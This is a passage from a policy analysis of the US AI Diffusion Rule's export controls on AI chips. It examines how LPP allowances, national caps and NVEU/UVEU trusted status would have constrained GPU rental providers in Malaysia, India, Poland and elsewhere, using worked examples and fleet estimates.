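
A corporate group could not have raised its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. For LPP, BIS defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so all the companies under that parent shared one limit, wherever they were. Suppose a Malaysian conglomerate owned a telephone company, a bank and a GPU rental business. If the bank had bought 1,000 H100s, the rental business could have bought only about 700, while an independent competitor could have bought the full 1,700.

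The definition would also have affected companies that lease their hardware. If the leasing arm of a Malaysian bank had bought servers for five rental companies, all five deliveries would have counted against the bank's single allowance, because the bank owned the chips. A leasing company from Japan or another Tier 1 country could have chosen to count each delivery against the allowance of the company operating the machines. Five operators could then have received up to 1,700 H100s each. A Tier 2 provider would therefore have had a reason to look for a Tier 1 lessor.

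The limit would have worked only if buyers were honest about who owned them. Patel and colleagues called LPP a loophole, because smugglers who already bought in small quantities could have continued, and because Huawei had used a network of shell companies to get other controlled technology. They conceded that the smugglers would have left more of a paper trail. BIS would have received a certification for each buyer and could have looked for suspicious patterns, such as a dozen new companies at one address. But it would usually have learned about a shipment only after the chips had left, unless the order was large enough to need advance notice.

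### Distributors, brokers and used servers

LPP covered exports and reexports "directly to a single ultimate consignee", but not transfers within a country. The notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* added that suppliers could not use LPP for shipments made through distributors, although the regulation allowed goods to pass through more than one intermediate consignee. Both could be true if a freight forwarder could handle a server on its way to a named buyer, but a distributor could not buy servers under LPP to hold in stock.

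This mattered because many small providers buy from distributors. A Malaysian distributor with H100 servers in a Kuala Lumpur warehouse could not have used LPP to sell them to a local rental company, since nothing would have crossed a border. The rental company would have had to order from abroad, or the distributor would have had to apply for a licence. If BIS had interpreted the ban on distributors strictly, even a distributor's sale from Singapore to Malaysia might not have qualified for LPP. In that case, LPP would have worked best for companies big enough to buy directly from the server maker.

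The rule would have pushed owners of surplus chips towards renting them out or selling them abroad. A provider in Kuala Lumpur could have sent 200 old H100s to a buyer in Jakarta under LPP, which covered reexports but not transfers within a country. It would have needed a licence to sell them to a competitor across the street, apparently even if it had imported them freely in 2023. The competitor could have rented the machines without a licence if they stayed where they were, since BIS did not regard renting as a transfer. Brokers who matched local sellers with local buyers would have had to arrange every deal subject to a licence.

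Such a licence might also have used up part of the national cap. H100s imported before 2025 did not count towards it, but a licensed sale from one Malaysian company to another could have made them count, even though the number of chips in Malaysia stayed the same. Sales of used gaming cards needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, because the exception for processors not designed for data centres covered local transfers too.

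The rule would also have complicated repairs. Sending a server to an outside repair shop counts as a transfer, so even an operator in Warsaw would have had to check for an exception first.

### A licence in competition with everyone else

A provider that wanted 3,000 B200s in one year could not have obtained them all through LPP. Its supplier would have had to apply for a licence, which BIS would have counted against the national cap of 790 million TPP. The main risk for the provider would have been that other buyers used up the cap before BIS reached the supplier's application.

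Patel and colleagues calculated that one cloud company could have used up a whole country's cap by building a cluster of 20,000 GB200s or 13,000 GB300s, for about $1 billion. An order of 2,000 chips would have used only a small part of the cap, but at that price it would have cost about $100 million, a very large sum for a small provider. The public dashboard would have given providers only limited warning that the cap was running out, because it would not have shown how many applications were pending.

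The risk was greatest for companies that borrow against future deliveries. Suppose a provider in Jakarta has a customer for 2,000 B200s and plans to install them in two batches of 1,000. It leases enough space and power for all of them, and its bank agrees to pay for each batch on delivery. The supplier gets a licence for the first batch, which uses 36 million TPP. Six months later it applies for the second, but BIS has since licensed 21,000 B200s (756 million TPP) for another company in Indonesia. The cap is full, so BIS refuses. The provider now pays rent on twice the space it can use and may have breached its contract with the customer.

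If BIS did not count the licensed chips against the provider's LPP allowance, the provider could have used LPP to import about 750 of the missing chips that year and the remaining 250 in January. LPP would have made little difference for an order five times as large.

The provider could have avoided the problem by applying for all 2,000 chips at the start. But every other buyer had the same reason to apply early, and a purchase order could be conditional on the licence, so ordering early cost little. If enough companies had done so, the cap would have filled with orders for chips that their buyers would not need for months. Applying early was also risky because the licence was normally valid for only one year. If the manufacturer fell behind, the licence could have expired before the servers shipped, and the supplier would have had to apply again under whatever remained of the cap. The regulation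 had no procedure for returning the undelivered TPP to the national total.

Lenders had another reason to be careful. A bank that finances GPUs usually expects to sell them if the borrower defaults. Under the rule, a sale to another company in Indonesia would have needed a licence, and a sale abroad a licence or an exception. If the cap was full, the bank might have had few lawful buyers in Indonesia. It would probably have lent less against the GPUs, or charged more.

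Before the compliance date, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised Asian data-centre operators, GPU rental companies and the banks that finance them to secure alternative sources of computing power and prepare their contracts for regulatory change. For the Jakarta provider, that could have meant a lease it could reduce, a loan conditional on the licence, and a customer contract that excused delay if BIS refused the licence. With little bargaining power, the provider would have found it hard to get the landlord, lender and customer all to agree.

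King & Wood Mallesons also reported a surge of shipments as companies tried to move chips before the requirements' start date in May 2025. In countries such as Malaysia and Poland, a provider with cash or credit could buy chips early without a licence, but one that needed a loan for each delivery was less able to do so.

### Trusted status in one country

An NVEU could import chips without individual licences, and its imports did not count towards the national cap. Any company could apply for NVEU status unless it or its ultimate parent was based in Macau or a D:5 country. The company did not have to be local to the country where it wanted to operate, but it needed a separate approval for each country. A Polish provider with sites in Warsaw and Prague would have had to apply twice.

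BIS capped each NVEU's total installed computing power in each country. The caps below come from AGORA's copy of the rule, with approximate conversions into chips.

| Period | Ceiling in TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 million | 60,000 | 26,400 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 million | 80,000 | 35,200 |
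| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 million | 120,000 | 52,800 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690 million | 170,000 | 74,700 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,482 million | 220,000 | 96,700 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,273 million | 270,000 | 118,700 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 140,700 |

The 320,000-GPU figure that analysts and law firms reported is correct for H100s, and it would have applied from January 2027 rather than the end of that year. By then, one NVEU could have had more than six times a country's normal allowance. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS set the ceilings one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

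No small provider would have come near these numbers. For a company with 3,000 chips, the benefit of NVEU status was that it could have signed a lease or a loan without worrying that a competitor would fill the cap. The rule set no minimum size and accepted a "credible plan" to meet the security standards instead of a record of meeting them, so a young company could in principle have qualified.

To become an NVEU, a Tier 2 company also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States, under BIS's guidelines for trusted operators (supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the regulations). A provider could therefore have finished its security work and still have had to wait for the two governments to reach an arrangement. Elsewhere the rule was looser, providing only that officials "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status. If either government later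 ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's approval.

Waiting for a decision on an application was also risky. Patel and colleagues noted that a company that kept buying chips might use up its LPP allowance, and perhaps the national cap, before learning that BIS had turned it down. If it stopped buying, it would lose customers to competitors that kept buying. Four departments had to take part in the review, as in the October 2024 programme, and the analysts doubted that they would be quick.

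### The conditions in supplement no. 10

Applicants to the October 2024 programme for data centres were asked to describe their security, whereas the January 2025 rule specified what security was required.

| Subject | Main duties of an NVEU |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Meet US federal standards at their strictest civilian level and pass an outside audit every year; follow National Security Agency advice on deploying AI; keep logs of use |
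| Building | Have no windows in the server core; meet parts of a US military building standard; employ a guard patrol at all hours or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | Vet everyone with access; run a programme to detect insider threats |
| Supply chain | End dependence on specified Chinese chips and network equipment; protect shipments from theft and tampering; dispose of old chips verifiably |
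| Ownership | Be free of control or influence from D:5 countries; report investments and loans from them |
| Reporting | Account for chips by site twice a year; report inventory and customers twice a year; keep records for five years and admit US inspectors |

The cybersecurity standard was FedRAMP High, which the US government applies to cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS did not require the provider to sell to the US government, but it did require an auditor that FedRAMP recognised and that had already certified a cloud service at the High level. A provider in Hanoi would have had to hire from a short list of mostly American firms. Large cloud providers that serve US agencies had already done much of the work needed to comply.

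The staffing rules could have restricted experienced technicians. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military, or for a company on the Entity List, was supposed to have an escort inside the data centre. Huawei is on that list, so a Malaysian network engineer who had once worked for its local subsidiary would have needed an escort. A former employee of any other Chinese company would have needed extra vetting for continuing ties. A hyperscaler can move such a person to another site, but a provider with twelve employees may have only one network engineer.

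The ownership rules were also harder on small private companies than on listed ones. An NVEU had to report every Chinese shareholding and loan. Holdings below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt, but only in companies whose shares trade mainly on an exchange in a Tier 1 country. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur would have had to report even a tiny stake held by a single Chinese angel investor. BIS would also have considered the company's financial viability, a difficult test for a business that relies on debt.

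BIS relaxed one requirement. Under the October 2024 programme, operators had to report how much computing power each customer used. The January rule's twice-yearly report required a list of current customers but no usage figures. However, the provider had to report on two schedules, with the inventory and customer list due in January and July and the chip accounts due in February and August.

NVEU applicants also had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the approved country. The rule suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, a method known as ping timing. Cloud providers also had to describe how they identified tenants and managed tenants' access, according to a copy of the application requirements on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs rules.

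### When someone else owns the building

Many small providers rent a few rows of racks in a landlord's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not exclude them. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) says the new programmes allow for one company owning the building, another owning the chips, and another providing the security. In its answers to common questions, BIS said that the owner of the chips should apply, name the other companies involved, and get written assurances from them if it could not certify everything itself.

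Getting those assurances would have been the hard part, because the provider controls its servers, software and employees, while the landlord controls the walls, guards, alarms, night technicians and often the network equipment that connects the building to the outside. The provider could not have removed windows from the server hall or replaced the building's main switches if they came from Huawei. A landlord might have made such changes for a customer that filled half the building, but it had little reason to do so for 60 racks, especially if its other tenants were Chinese cloud companies with no interest in American inspections.

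The rule was less clear about landlords with Chinese shareholders. Its ownership test formally applied to the NVEU, its parents and its subsidiaries, not to its landlord, but the landlord's assurances had to be consistent with the same guidelines. The rule did not explain how far this requirement extended to the landlord's owners, so a prudent tenant would have asked about them before signing a lease.

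Hogan Lovells explained that if one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed VEU status. In one common way of financing small providers, a leasing company or investment fund buys the GPUs and the provider runs them. The fund would have had to go through the same examination as the provider, including the checks on its investors. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling is probably not an operator. One that also restarts servers and replaces parts is closer to being one, and the rule did not define the boundary precisely.

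The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in an advisory in the National Law Review, warns that landlords outside the United States may be liable under the EAR if restricted GPUs or sanctioned users are present in their buildings, even through a tenant's tenant. It suggests they find out which GPUs they host and who owns and uses them. This advice concerns the EAR in general, not only the AI Diffusion Rule, but a landlord that followed it would have demanded much of the same information from its small tenants that BIS wanted from NVEUs.

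For a tenant with 1,000 GPUs, LPP or an ordinary licence would usually have made more sense than NVEU status. Neither required it to meet the supplement no. 10 standards. A provider would have had more reason to apply for NVEU status if it had thousands of GPUs and its own building, and the national cap was about to fill.

### Small providers based in Tier 1

A Dutch rental company adding machines in Amsterdam would have had none of these problems. License Exception AIA would have let it buy any number of chips there or in any other Tier 1 country, and trade used servers locally with other Tier 1 companies.

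AIA covered only Tier 1 destinations. To build in Warsaw, the Dutch company would have needed LPP, a licence, NVEU status for Poland, or universal status (UVEU), which covered many countries. It also could not have sent its old H100s from Amsterdam to a Polish subsidiary without authorisation, because its AIA certification prohibited this.

The Dutch company would still have been better placed in Warsaw than a Polish competitor. BIS promised to presume approval for licences to Tier 1 companies, although the rule did not make clear whether those licences could be refused once the cap was reached. The company could also have applied to be an NVEU in Poland, and the guidelines expressly required a government arrangement only for companies from Tier 2.

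The LPP allowance belonged to the whole corporate group, so the Dutch company's sites in Warsaw, Lisbon and Johor would have shared 1,700 H100s a year, whereas three local companies would have had 1,700 each. The Dutch company could have avoided this shared limit by using the choice BIS gave Tier 1 owners. If it owned the chips and independent local firms operated them, it could have counted each delivery against the local firm's allowance and placed up to 5,100 H100s a year in the three countries.

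Patel and colleagues expected the rule to leave most of the largest "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting GPUs, unaffected, because they would keep expanding in Tier 1 and get licences for Tier 2. Their examples included Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam, and G42, a large company from Abu Dhabi. This is plausible for companies with lawyers, government contacts and sites in several countries, but a provider with one data centre and all its customers in Jakarta could not have shifted its growth to a Tier 1 location such as Frankfurt.

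### Duties towards customers

How closely a provider had to watch its customers depended mainly on how it had bought its chips. The LPP certification included no promise about renting. A Malaysian provider that had imported 1,000 H100s under LPP could have rented them to a company in Beijing to train an ordinary model, subject to the old prohibitions on weapons and military work and to any sanctions. BIS might have attached conditions on customers to a licence. Under AIA, a Tier 1 provider promised not to rent out its chips to train controlled models for companies from outside Tier 1.

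NVEUs accepted the strictest terms. They needed permission from BIS to train a controlled model if the site was outside Tier 1 or the customer was based outside it. They could run finished models for anyone, and fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the computation used in the original training. King & Wood Mallesons concluded that the rule effectively closed this route to companies that wanted to scale up frontier AI development, because they would need trusted status to get enough chips, but that status barred them from using the chips for that purpose. NVEUs also had to ensure that Chinese military and intelligence bodies did not use their equipment, and that nobody used it for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

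The rule placed the weights of controlled models under a new entry on the US control list, 4E091. Both initial and later training counted toward the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. ArentFox Schiff explained that a model derived from an open-weight one kept the open-weight exemption unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the computation used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Because BIS also tied the exemption for closed models to the best open-weight model, the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

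The warning to providers about training such models for customers based outside Tier 1 was number 28 on BIS's list of "red flags", or signs that a transaction may lead to a violation. A red flag does not prohibit a sale, but the seller is supposed to resolve it before going ahead. This one applied to customers from Poland, India and Malaysia as well as those from China and the rest of D:5. King & Wood Mallesons and several other law firms described it more narrowly than it was worded, as a warning to American providers that served US subsidiaries of foreign companies.

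If a provider in Kuala Lumpur had rented 10,000 H100s for ten months to a developer from Jakarta, and the developer had trained a closed model past the threshold, American law would have covered the model's weights. It would have applied because controlled chips produced the weights, even though neither company was American and the training took place in Malaysia. Sending the weights to Jakarta would have required a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial, as it would have for a developer from Beijing. If the provider had not asked about the developer's plans, and the developer had sent the weights home without a licence, BIS might have accused the provider of aiding the violation.

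The developer could have avoided the licence by publishing the weights, because the rule did not restrict intentional publication. Harithas thought this would encourage Tier 2 countries to turn to open-source AI and could strengthen China, the largest contributor of open models. But a developer that had paid for ten months on 10,000 H100s might have been reluctant to give the weights away.

Controls on model weights could also have restricted providers that only ran finished models. An American developer could have used AIA to store its own weights abroad, but only in a data centre that met the cybersecurity, building and staff standards in supplement no. 10. In addition, an NVEU could have kept such weights outside Tier 1 only in a facility that a Tier 1 company owned or operated. A Malaysian company running its own data centre could therefore have met every security standard and still have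 been unable to host the most advanced closed models.

Patel and colleagues argued that the rule made customer confidentiality "effectively illegal", because cloud providers would have to know what customers were doing on clusters of more than about 10,000 GPUs. This overstates the duty for most small providers. A customer using a full year's LPP allowance of 1,700 H100s would have needed almost five years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a provider could have ruled that out from the size and length of the contract. NVEUs of any size could offer less privacy, because they generally had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied, and a list of current customers every six months after that.

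## Trusted status for large clouds, and the two routes compared

Companies from Tier 1 countries, including large American clouds, could have applied for a separate trusted status called universal validated end user (UVEU). Unlike an NVEU, a UVEU would not have had to give BIS its customer list. One approval would have let it build data centres in any country outside Tier 3, and its chips would not have counted toward any national cap. In exchange, it would have had to keep most of its computing power in Tier 1. BIS set the limits on UVEUs as percentages of each company's total computing power, whereas the limits on a provider in Kuala Lumpur were fixed quantities.

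### One approval for many countries

To qualify, a company needed its headquarters or its ultimate parent in a Tier 1 country. Either was enough, so this test was looser than the one for AIA, which looked at both. Read literally, it admitted the Warsaw subsidiary of a German group, and even a Berlin company with an owner in Abu Dhabi. A European company with a Chinese owner would still not have qualified, because the security guidelines ruled out control or influence from D:5 countries. Patel and colleagues gave the example of Volvo, a carmaker with its headquarters in Sweden and a Chinese majority owner. A locally owned company from Malaysia, India or Poland could not become a UVEU, however large or secure it was.

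UVEUs and NVEUs had to meet the same security standards in supplement no. 10. Patel and colleagues expected Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta to qualify without much trouble. The terms of approval differed, according to AGORA's copy of the regulation.

| | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies | Headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 | Companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 |
| Area covered | All countries outside Tier 3 | One country for each approval |
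| Time for a decision | 30 days from a complete application, "as appropriate" | No deadline |
| Extra conditions at approval | None beyond supplement no. 10 | Possible, depending on the location |
| Customer lists | None | With the application and twice a year |
| Plan to prove that chips stay in the country | None | Part of the application |
| Limit on quantity | A share of the company's total fleet | A ceiling in TPP for each country |

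Even after approval, a UVEU had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new data centre, and 60 days before moving chips from one country to another or starting work in a country it had not named before. BIS could then require a licence for the move or set conditions for entering the country. A company that spends two years building a data centre can easily give six months' notice, but a small provider that leases finished space and can install servers within weeks would have paid rent on empty racks for most of that time.

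Local companies could also have lost some business. If a UVEU owned chips that another company operated, the regulation required the operator to be a UVEU too. A Malaysian company could not get that status, so an American cloud could not have hired one to run its servers in Johor under a UVEU approval. But the preamble required only that both companies have "a VEU authorization", so a Malaysian NVEU would have qualified. Either way, the cloud could still have leased the building from a Malaysian landlord if the landlord signed the necessary certifications.

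### A share of the fleet

The Bureau of Industry and Security set three limits on where a UVEU could place its computing power, and the figures are the same in the preamble and the regulation.

| Location of the chips | American UVEU | UVEU from another Tier 1 country |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | At most 50% | No limit |
| Outside Tier 1 | At most 25% | At most 25% |
| In any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | At most 7% |

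A Dutch UVEU therefore did not have to keep any chips in the Netherlands. It could have put all of them in the United States, or three-quarters in Finland and the rest across at least four Tier 2 countries. An American UVEU that put the maximum 25 per cent of its chips in Tier 2 countries could have put another 25 per cent in Tier 1 partners such as Japan and Germany.

*Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, infers that the rule aimed to concentrate the computing power for large training runs in the United States and "trustworthy" partners, in part by requiring American hyperscalers to keep at least half of their computing power at home. However, this requirement would have applied only to companies with UVEU status. An American cloud without that status could have installed any number of chips in Germany or Japan under AIA, but would have needed some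 other authorisation for each Tier 2 country.

The percentages applied to the total TPP of the most strictly controlled chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Google's in-house processors would have counted if they were fast enough, but rented chips would not have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies. So a hyperscaler that had reached 7 per cent in Malaysia could apparently have rented more machines there from a local provider, which would have had to import them under LPP, a licence or its own NVEU status.

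A percentage limit favours a company with a large fleet. Suppose a company has E chips outside Malaysia and wants to install M chips of the same type there. The new chips also add to its total, so the limit is:

M ≤ 0.07 × (E + M), which gives M ≤ 0.075 × E

A company with 10,000 H100s elsewhere could have installed about 750 in Malaysia, while one with a million could have installed about 75,000, 50% more than the cap for the whole country. Each additional 1,000 chips in Texas would have allowed 75 more in Malaysia. A Malaysian provider could not have raised its own limit by adding chips abroad, since neither LPP nor the national cap depended on how many it owned there.

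The next table starts from the total fleet, including the chips in Tier 2, and compares the result with the limits on other buyers.

| Total fleet, in H100s | Most in one Tier 2 country | Most in all of Tier 2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 2,500 | Less than half of one year's LPP allowance |
| 24,300 | 1,700 | 6,100 | One year's LPP allowance |
| 100,000 | 7,000 | 25,000 | About four years of LPP |
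| 714,000 | 50,000 | 179,000 | The normal national cap |
| 5 million | 350,000 | 1.25 million | More than an NVEU's ceiling of 320,000 in 2027 |

UVEU status could therefore have left a small Tier 1 provider worse off. The limits covered chips a company "installed", with no exception for those it had bought under LPP or a licence. A UVEU with fewer than about 24,300 H100s in total could have placed fewer chips in Poland than any Polish start-up could have bought in its first year.

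The last row of the table describes a real company. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It converts other processors into H100 equivalents by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same result as TPP. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, also from Epoch AI, puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at 71 per cent, or about 14 million H100s, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If all five had become UVEUs, their combined limit in a single Tier 2 country would have been about a million H100s, 20 times what all companies without trusted status could have licensed there.

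These figures are rough because Epoch AI attributes chips to companies without applying strict legal tests of ownership. Some of the chips belong partly to investors or data-centre developers, and BIS might have excluded some of those from a company's total. But even if the correct figures were half as large, the hyperscalers' combined limit would have been ten times the national cap.

### Four companies under the rule

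The four companies below are invented. Each buys chips from 2025 through 2027, and the first appears a second time with faster chips. All figures assume the rule was enforced as BIS wrote it.

| Company and plan | Likely route | Paperwork | Ceiling | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian provider, 1,000 H100s a year | LPP | Certification from the buyer; supplier's emails to BIS | About 1,700 H100s a year | Purchases by the rest of its corporate group; a supplier selling from stock in Malaysia |
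| The same provider, 1,000 B200s a year | LPP for 744, licence for 256 | The same, plus a contract and a licence application each year | 93 eight-chip servers a year under LPP; Malaysia's cap for the rest | Other buyers filling the cap |
| Indian provider, 15,000 H100s in three years | LPP and licences, or NVEU | Yearly licence applications, or a full security application | India's cap of 50,000 H100s, shared; 40,000 and rising for an NVEU | A full cap; no arrangement between India and the United States |
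| Dutch provider with 20,000 H100s in Tier 1, adding 4,000 in Poland | LPP and one licence | Certification, contract and licence application | About 1,700 H100s a year under LPP; Poland's cap for the rest, perhaps not binding | LPP purchases at its other Tier 2 sites; a full cap, if it applied |
| American hyperscaler, 50,000 H100s in Malaysia | UVEU | One application, 180 days' notice of the site, twice-yearly accounts and a yearly audit | 7% of its total fleet | A fleet smaller than about 714,000 H100s; conditions on entering Malaysia |

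### The Malaysian provider

A thousand H100s fill 125 servers and have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, 59 per cent of the yearly LPP allowance. Exporting them would have required the usual certification, plus an advance email to BIS if all 125 servers had travelled together. Five shipments of 25 servers would each have been just under the size that required the email.

By the end of 2027, the provider would have added 3,000 H100s without using any of Malaysia's cap or waiting for a U.S. government decision. It would have had room for another 700 a year. The most likely obstacles would have been a parent group that had already used part of the shared allowance and a supplier that sold from stock in Malaysia.

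With B200s, the same 125 servers would have had a TPP of 36 million, a third more than the LPP allowance. The provider could have bought 93 servers under LPP and would have needed a licence for the other 32, which had a TPP of 9.2 million, just over 1 per cent of Malaysia's cap. Over three years, the servers needing a licence would have totalled 27.6 million TPP, or 3.5 per cent of the cap.

A provider would have done best to use LPP before the licence, in case BIS counted licensed chips against that year's LPP allowance. If the LPP servers arrived first, the question would not have come up that year.

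This is a small licence, and BIS would have presumed approval while the cap had room. Still, a quarter of the provider's growth would have depended on how quickly other companies used up the cap. If the cap had filled at the beginning of 2025, the provider would have had 2,232 B200s by the end of 2027 instead of 3,000. At 93 servers a year, it would have reached 3,000 in January 2029, assuming LPP stayed the same.

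A provider using LPP would have had some choice of hardware. Nvidia's H200 performs the same number of calculations per second as the H100 but has more memory, which does not count toward TPP. LPP would have allowed 1,000 H200s a year, or 440 B200s, which have the same total TPP. Customers that run finished models might have been content with H200s, but a customer that wanted a large block of the newest chips would have gone elsewhere.

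### The Indian provider

Fifteen thousand H100s have a TPP of about 237 million. Under licences alone, they would have taken 30 per cent of India's cap, which therefore had room for only three such companies. The same number of B200s would have taken 68 per cent, leaving room for less than half the chips of a second company with the same plan.

The provider could have reduced its dependence on the cap by using LPP every year. If it bought 5,000 H100s a year, about 1,700 could have come under LPP and 3,300 under a licence. The licensed chips would have totalled 9,900 after three years, or 20 per cent of the cap, and required at least three licence applications.

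As an NVEU, the company would not have had this worry, because even its initial ceiling would have been far above its needs. But it would have had to meet the security standards, and it could only have lobbied in New Delhi for the missing arrangement between India and the United States.

The most practical plan would probably have been to start with LPP and licences while applying for NVEU status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not settle in its FAQ whether chips that a company had licensed before becoming an NVEU would have kept counting against the national cap. If BIS had moved those chips to the company's own allowance, approving one large Indian provider would have freed space under the cap for smaller ones. Otherwise, the provider's earlier chips would have permanently used up part of the national cap, even though it no longer needed that space.

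### The Dutch provider in Poland

UVEU status would not have let the Dutch company install all 4,000 H100s it wanted in Warsaw. The new site would have brought its fleet to 24,000 H100s, and the 7 per cent limit would have allowed only 1,680 of them there, less than half of what it wanted, even after it had done all the security work.

Without trusted status, the company could have taken 1,700 GPUs under LPP in the first year and asked its supplier to apply for a licence for the remaining 2,300. That licence would have used 4.6 per cent of Poland's cap. The company could also have avoided the licence by taking 1,700 in 2025, 1,700 in 2026 and the last 600 in January 2027. Both plans assume that it was not using LPP elsewhere. If Poland's cap had filled before the supplier applied, the outcome would have depended on whether BIS gave priority to the cap or to its promise to Tier 1 companies.

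The company could also have sought NVEU status for Poland. This status had no percentage limits, and its opening ceiling of 40,000 H100s was ten times what the company needed. The security standards and customer reports would have been hard to justify for 4,000 chips, but not for 20,000. NVEU status would therefore have allowed more than UVEU status for a medium-sized Tier 1 company that wanted a big site in one Tier 2 country. UVEU status suited companies with large fleets at home and sites in many countries.

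### The American hyperscaler in Malaysia

Harithas argued that American and allied clouds build where power is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer incentives, whether or not those places suit American security policy. Malaysia was attracting them for these reasons. To install 50,000 H100s there as a UVEU, a company needed about 714,000 in total. At least 536,000 of those had to be in Tier 1 countries, including at least 357,000 in the United States.

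The data-graphics site Voronoi published Epoch AI's estimates of four American companies' fleets in mid-2024. The last column below shows how many H100s each company could have added in Malaysia if it had none there already.

| Company | Estimated fleet in mid-2024, in H100s | Most it could have installed in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.24 million | about 93,000 |
| Microsoft, including OpenAI | 660,000 | about 49,700 |
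| Meta | 400,000 | about 30,100 |
| Amazon | 290,000 | about 21,800 |

On these numbers, Google could have gone ahead, Microsoft would have been about 300 chips short, and Meta and Amazon would have had to wait until their fleets grew. The data are not precise enough to support such a narrow margin for Microsoft, but the result fits with what Patel and colleagues found in January 2025 from their own records of individual data centres. They wrote that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it up to the limit, and that Oracle was far over it. They did not expect the other two limits to constrain the big American clouds, which already had well over half their chips in the United States and more than three-quarters in Tier 1.

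The 7 per cent limit would soon have become easier to meet. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned an average of about 2.3 million H100s each. A company of that size could have placed about 160,000 in Malaysia under the limit, while the national cap would have stayed at 50,000. The four companies' holdings differ widely, and the older and newer estimates may not have used the same methods, but all the evidence points to very rapid growth.

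Faster chips would also have affected the two kinds of limit differently. Fifty thousand B200s have the computing power of about 114,000 H100s, so a UVEU would have needed a fleet equivalent to 1.6 million H100s before it could install them in Malaysia. If it sent its newest chips abroad while its American data centres still ran on H100s, it would have reached 7 per cent sooner. But once it had replaced the chips at home as well, 7 per cent of its TPP would again have been 7 per cent of its chips. A Malaysian provider's LPP allowance would have permanently covered fewer chips after the same change of generation.

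A hyperscaler without trusted status would have been a serious threat to local companies. By Patel and colleagues' more exact figure for the H100's TPP, the national cap was 49,901 chips, so a licensed project of 50,000 would have needed more than the whole cap.

An American company whose fleet was too small to meet the UVEU percentage limits, as Oracle's apparently was, could instead have applied to be an NVEU in Malaysia. Those limits did not apply to NVEUs, whose ceiling for the second quarter of 2025 was 60,000 H100s. An American applicant might not have needed a government arrangement. It probably could not have escaped the 7 per cent limit by holding both statuses, because a UVEU's limit counted all the chips that it and its affiliates owned. Patel and colleagues' judgement that Oracle was far over the limits therefore applies only to the UVEU route, and the NVEU route might have been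 open.

### Real fleets outside the United States

Most GPU rental companies do not publish how many chips they have running. Their announcements often describe orders or plans, but still give a sense of scale.

India is the best comparison for the smaller cases. In January 2025, its government named ten companies to supply 18,693 GPUs to a national AI programme. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, offered 9,216 of them, and the other nine offered an average of about 1,050 each. Some of these chips were weaker than the H100. Like the Malaysian provider in the first case, a company offering that average number could have bought as many again every year under LPP. The national cap would have mattered little to such companies until they moved to B200s or won a much larger customer.

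Yotta was closer to the second case. In late 2023, it announced plans for 16,384 H100s by the middle of 2024 and 32,768 GPUs by the end of 2025. If the second half of that order had been H100s bought under licence, it would have used a third of India's cap. Any of the earlier chips that arrived after 15 May 2025 would also have needed an exception, a licence or trusted status. Yotta had good reason to want NVEU status. Its smaller competitors would have benefited too, because Yotta's purchases would have stopped using up the cap they shared.

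The rule would have had little effect on European companies from Tier 1 countries at home. The French cloud company Scaleway installed a cluster of 1,016 H100s in 2023 and could have added to it without limit under AIA. Nebius, a Dutch company, planned to install more than 22,000 chips of the B200's generation in 2025. If each performed like a B200, 22,000 chips would total 792 million TPP, slightly more than a whole Tier 2 country could license in three years. Nebius could have bought them all without a licence for its sites in Finland, France and the United States. If it became a UVEU, those chips would have allowed it to place the equivalent of about 3,500 H100s in any one Tier 2 country, roughly as many as it could have sent there in two years under LPP.

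This supports Patel and colleagues' view that Nebius would have been largely unaffected, but they are less convincing when they say the same of G42. As an Abu Dhabi company, G42 could not have become a UVEU or used AIA, even for a data centre in France or Texas. Patel and colleagues themselves explained that a Tier 2 company would need NVEU status to install large numbers of chips in a Tier 1 country. G42 had money and strong connections in Washington, so it might well have obtained licences and approvals, but it would have needed them for every country where it wanted to grow.

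*Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relied on estimates that the hyperscalers Microsoft and Meta each received 150,000 H100s in 2023. Each would thus have received in one year three times as many as a Tier 2 country could have licensed from 2025 through 2027.

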